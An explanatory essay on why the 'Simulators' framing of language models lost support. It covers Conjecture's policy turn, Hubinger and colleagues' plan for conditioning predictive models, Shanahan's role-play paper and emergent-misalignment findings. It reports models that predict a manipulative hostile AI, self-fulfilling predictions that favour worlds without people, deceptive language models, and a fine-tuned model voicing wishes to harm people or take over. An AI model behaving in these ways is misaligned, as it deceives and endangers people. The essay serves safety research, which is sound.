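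### Did policy replace the technical plan?

Conjecture's policy position followed logically from its technical plan. In its February 2023 proposal, the company had acknowledged that cognitive emulation was the slower path to AGI. A footnote in the MAGIC paper, which Miotti co-wrote while employed at Conjecture, gives cognitive emulation as an example of a safer design but states more bluntly that such systems cannot compete with black boxes that have more computing power. The company's policy work therefore assumed that its main technical proposal would lose an unrestricted race.

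MAGIC would have had time to develop such designs without competitors, and it would have kept them secret. Hausenloy and colleagues worried that a leaked method for getting the same ability out of a smaller black box would make the largest models much stronger. Leahy published so little about cognitive emulation for a similar reason.

Conjecture's technical and policy work also overlapped for a long time. The company published its roadmap for cognitive software two months after "The Compendium". But even in 2023, not all of its work was technical. The intern had heard on arrival that Conjecture was pursuing cognitive emulation, and was confused to find that people's work did not fit that description.

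The leaders' demands also changed. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues described their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship", with one institution that would continue to build advanced AI. ControlAI now asks for a prohibition and says no method exists to control a superintelligent system. Its campaign does not depend on cognitive emulation or any other design working.

After writing out the argument for stopping everyone, the intern concluded that technical work mattered much less than they had thought. If governments stop the race, a safe design is no longer urgent, and if they don't, a design that cannot compete will not help. Cognitive emulation would still matter if a ban were temporary, like the twenty-year one in "A Narrow Path", because someone would need to know what to build when it ended.

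## Did the simulator framing lose support elsewhere for the same reasons?

Conjecture was short of money and expected AGI within a few years when it judged the simulator work, so its verdict may reflect those circumstances more than the value of the idea. In early 2023, two outside groups built on "Simulators", one to plan how to get useful work safely out of a very capable predictor, and the other to find a way to talk about chatbots without treating them as people.

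### Asking a predictor for research

Evan Hubinger started the safety plan at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian alignment nonprofit, and finished it at Anthropic. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) assumed that someone had trained a very capable language model that only made predictions, and asked how people could use it. They thought Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis was basically right, but doubted that such a model would simulate one writer at a time. What people write depends on what is happening around them, so the model would need to represent the wider world, in detail near the writer and more roughly further away.

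They compared the training data to the view from a camera. The process that collects web pages turns the world into text, much as a camera turns a scene into pictures. A prompt is like one more picture. The model infers which states of the world would probably have produced it, then predicts what the camera would show next. If the prompt is a report that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, a good predictor infers that the treasure is already there. Users can choose only the prompt and have no way to tell the model what is actually true of the world behind it.

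Hubinger and colleagues proposed describing to a model a world in which people had probably done excellent alignment research, then having it predict what those people wrote. They tried a small version on text-davinci-003. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, Christiano's organisation, it wrote an introduction promising a full solution. They said they couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt or just what such a report would sound like.

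### How a prediction could do harm

Hubinger and colleagues worried most that the model would predict what an AI would write instead of what a person would. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess meant that exceptional people had played it, but in 2022 it almost certainly meant a computer had. The same could become true of research. If a prompt describes something people are very unlikely to achieve, such as a full solution to alignment within a year, the most likely explanation may be that a hostile superintelligence faked it to manipulate its readers. The model would then predict what such a system would publish. That could be dangerous even if the model were far from superintelligent, just as nobody should take advice from a person trying their best to act like a hostile superintelligence.

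Bayes' rule shows how this limits what a user can ask for. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret, and that such a system could fake anything the prompt describes. (These figures are invented.) If people would achieve the described breakthrough with probability 1 in 100, the probability that the AI is behind it is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

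If people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of achieving it, the figure is about 91%. The user gets human research only by asking for something people might plausibly do.

One remedy was to describe a world where advanced AI is unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues suggested a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work. The war would be hypothetical, and the user would need only the research the model predicts the survivors would produce. But describing a future war can't reduce the probability that a hostile AI already exists. Users also can't get around the limit by feeding one answer into the next prompt, because a year of research appearing overnight would itself suggest that an AI produced it.

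Hubinger and colleagues called a second danger self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, traders who see a forecast that a share price will fall may sell and make it fall. As Janus had argued, training doesn't reward a model for steering events, but Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't discourage steering either. A model that looked for self-fulfilling predictions would favour predictable worlds, and so might favour ones in which people have died, because living people are harder to predict.

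The third danger was "anthropic capture", in which the model concludes that its training data came from a simulation. A future AI could run many such simulations and alter them to change the model's predictions. No prompt can rule this out, because a simulation could contain the same prompt. Hubinger and colleagues thought training would have to solve the problem, probably with interpretability tools as a check.

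Even without these dangers, the method could produce only work that some group of people could have done. "Conditioning Predictive Models" describes it as the safest known way to get work of up to that level from AI, and expresses the hope that this would be enough to help align the next, stronger models.

### What happened to the plan

Hubinger and colleagues ended with several pages of open questions and invited other researchers to work on them. Some could be tested with little more than a prompt. For example, researchers could give a model a passage from an electromagnetism textbook, changed so that space had seven dimensions, and see whether it wrote science fiction, repeated the real book or worked out the physics.

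There is no public sign that any organisation set up a team for this agenda. Anthropic funded Hubinger for other work. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, October 2024) introduced the team of that name, which he led, and connected its work to a review required by the company's voluntary safety policy. Two months later, in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), he discussed "model organisms of misalignment", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the cause and look for a fix.

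### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) had the more modest aim of letting people use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" about chatbots without crediting them with human minds. Murray Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds at EleutherAI. *Nature* published the paper later that year, which brought Janus's ideas to many scientists who had never read LessWrong.

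Shanahan and colleagues described a chatbot in two ways. The simpler is that it plays one character, set by its instructions. The more accurate is that it maintains many possible characters at once, and each line of the conversation rules some out. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot told to think of an object doesn't choose one, but only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, learns the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. They noted that a chatbot could avoid this by writing the object down in text hidden from the player. Many of today's assistants do reason in hidden text, so the example fits them less well.

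The same approach separates three kinds of false statement. A chatbot that is making things up will give very different answers when the user regenerates the reply. One whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say every time that France are the champions, because a well-informed person would have said so in 2018. One playing a liar may also give the same answer each time, but it has to tell different lies to people who know different things. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A tester could pose as each buyer and compare the answers.

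Shanahan and colleagues described these tests but did not run them. They also made no safety recommendations, although they shared Janus's worry that a simulated character can do real harm. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan considered whether it makes sense to call such characters conscious.

### Did assistants replace the thing the theory described?

The simulator framing may have lost support because AI companies replaced base models with post-trained assistants as their main products. If so, we would expect people who worked on the framing to have seen post-training as its limit and moved on to studying post-trained models.

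Both groups did acknowledge that limit. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and said the distinction between simulator and simulacra might start to break down after fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that a model is still a predictor after RLHF, which only changes what it predicts. They wrote that none of their safety methods would apply if the hypothesis was false. In their example, a model trained to be helpful might at first predict a very helpful agent, but further training could remove everything except the part that pursues the agent's goal, leaving a model that pursues the goal instead of predicting an agent that does.

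The industry also went against their main recommendation. They wanted models to predict people, but companies trained models to answer as AIs. They recognised that companies might refuse the recommendation because a model that predicts a human assistant will say it is human if asked, which would confuse customers and might break a rule in the proposed European AI Act. More recent evidence suggests that post-training does more than select a character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are generating a text themselves.

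Hubinger's later statements fit this explanation. In an online discussion, he put the chance that pretraining alone would produce a coherent, deceptive agent at about 5 to 10%, and said he had thought it unlikely since mid-2022. He had once put the chance of deceptive language models at 30% if systems like GPT became the first to transform the world, but he explained that this included cases where training after pretraining had made the RLHF conditioning hypothesis false. He seems to have kept his view of base models and decided that later training was the greater danger. That gave him a good reason to change subject, though it doesn't prove that this was why he did.

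Conjecture's case does little to support this explanation. Its leaders criticised "Simulators" a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they objected that the essay hadn't helped alignment researchers, not that it described the wrong kind of model. The explanation also applies to only part of the framing. Post-training weakened Janus's safety argument but not the description of chatbots as characters, which researchers have since extended to assistants.

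### Did it lack a method?

Another explanation is that "Simulators" gave people a vocabulary but no research to do with it. If so, we would expect researchers to have agreed with the framing but rarely used it, and its most striking confirmations to have come from people working on something else.

This is roughly what happened with emergent misalignment. In February 2025, a team working with Owain Evans reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would slip security holes into someone's program. A malicious person is much more likely to do it than a helpful one, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. When the user asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of malice, and a model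 trained on such requests does not become broadly hostile.

Anyone who took "Simulators" seriously could have predicted this result, but nobody guided by the essay published the experiment first. In a 2026 LessWrong post, an advocate of the framing described talking to two of the researchers who worked on the insecure-code study. They had read the essay but weren't thinking about it when they ran their experiments, and the results surprised them. The advocate thought supporters of the framing could have run the same experiments at least a year earlier. This is the best evidence for this explanation because it comes from someone who believes the theory is right and useful.

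Janus made a similar point in a comment written after the role-play paper appeared. Janus was surprised that *Nature* had accepted the paper, because neither it nor "Simulators" made the kind of claim that academics usually count as substantial. Janus also listed work still to be done, including making the comparison with physics more precise and finding out whether deception could arise in a simulator.

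*Conditioning Predictive Models* counts against this explanation, because it did offer a method. It explained what to ask a model and why each approach might fail, and it listed dozens of experiments, but it attracted no team. Some of its questions were hard to test, since no model in 2023 could do the research that the plan relied on. Other researchers can more easily take up an experiment that produces a surprising result in a few weeks, as the insecure-code one did, than a plan for a future model.

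Conjecture's case supports this explanation more strongly than any of the others. The company's leaders judged research by whether it let people do something new, and they said "Simulators" had failed that test. Even if they were wrong about the essay's long-term value, they could have been right that in November 2022 it gave their staff nothing obvious to do next.

### Did it depend on too few people?

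If the framing depended on a few enthusiasts, work on it should have stopped when they left or lost interest. Janus's comments support this. Janus wrote that "Simulators" probably wouldn't exist if other people hadn't insisted on it, and that its ideas were mostly two years old when it came out. Requests to explain or defend it sometimes frustrated Janus, who hadn't been motivated to write much more on LessWrong that built on it. Someone who feels that way is unlikely to recruit and manage a research team.

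The circle of researchers was small outside Conjecture too. Hubinger and colleagues thanked McDonell and Reynolds, and credited them with suggesting that training text be marked with its date and web address so that a user could ask for a document from a particular place and time. The two efforts of early 2023 were therefore not fully independent.

Hubinger stayed in alignment research and, unlike Janus, had his own team at a wealthy company. He still chose to study something else, which a shortage of people can't explain.

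Janus left within weeks of the retrospective, so we can't tell from Conjecture's case whether the simulator work would have continued if Janus had stayed, or whether Janus would have stayed if the company had wanted more of it. Outsiders carried on the sparse autoencoder work after its authors had left Conjecture, which suggests that losing the original authors does the most damage when others don't know how to continue.

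### Did it no longer need a sponsor?

The most favourable explanation is that the framing succeeded. If everyone already thinks of language models as playing characters, no organisation needs to fund a project to argue for the idea. We would then expect later researchers to treat it as background, and many now do. By early 2023, Astral Codex Ten had explained the essay to a wide readership, describing a simulator as something that wears many masks. Marks and colleagues do not claim that their model of assistants is original, and they credit Janus, Hubinger and Shanahan, among others.

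Researchers kept using the simulator idea after Conjecture stopped supporting it, though they now mostly say "personas" instead of "simulacra". *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how several models represent different characters internally, and found that these representations differ mainly in how closely they resemble that of the default assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) builds a training method on the hypothesis, which it credits to Janus and others, that pretraining teaches models to simulate the people in their training text.

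But these studies appeared more than three years after Conjecture lost interest, and the idea spread unevenly in between. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said in February 2023 that AI safety had not fully absorbed the lesson of "Simulators". The advocate on LessWrong said in 2026 that many alignment researchers still paid little attention to it. For one of their studies, Evans's collaborators asked other researchers what results they expected, and most were surprised by the results too. People seem to have learned to describe chatbots as playing characters long before they used the idea to make predictions.

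This explanation can't be tested against Conjecture's decision, because most of the spread came after it. The experienced researchers who found the framing unhelpful in 2022 may already have thought that way, or may have understood it and seen no use for it. The retrospective does not say which.

The safety plan that Hubinger and colleagues built on the framing has not become common practice. They worried that a model would predict what an AI would write, and among other remedies they considered removing AI-written text from its training data. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about AIs that behave well, to give the assistant better examples. They cite an experiment in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data improved the finished assistant's behaviour. Both groups assume that a model's behaviour depends on the characters in its training text,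 but Marks and colleagues also accept that companies will keep selling models that answer as AIs.
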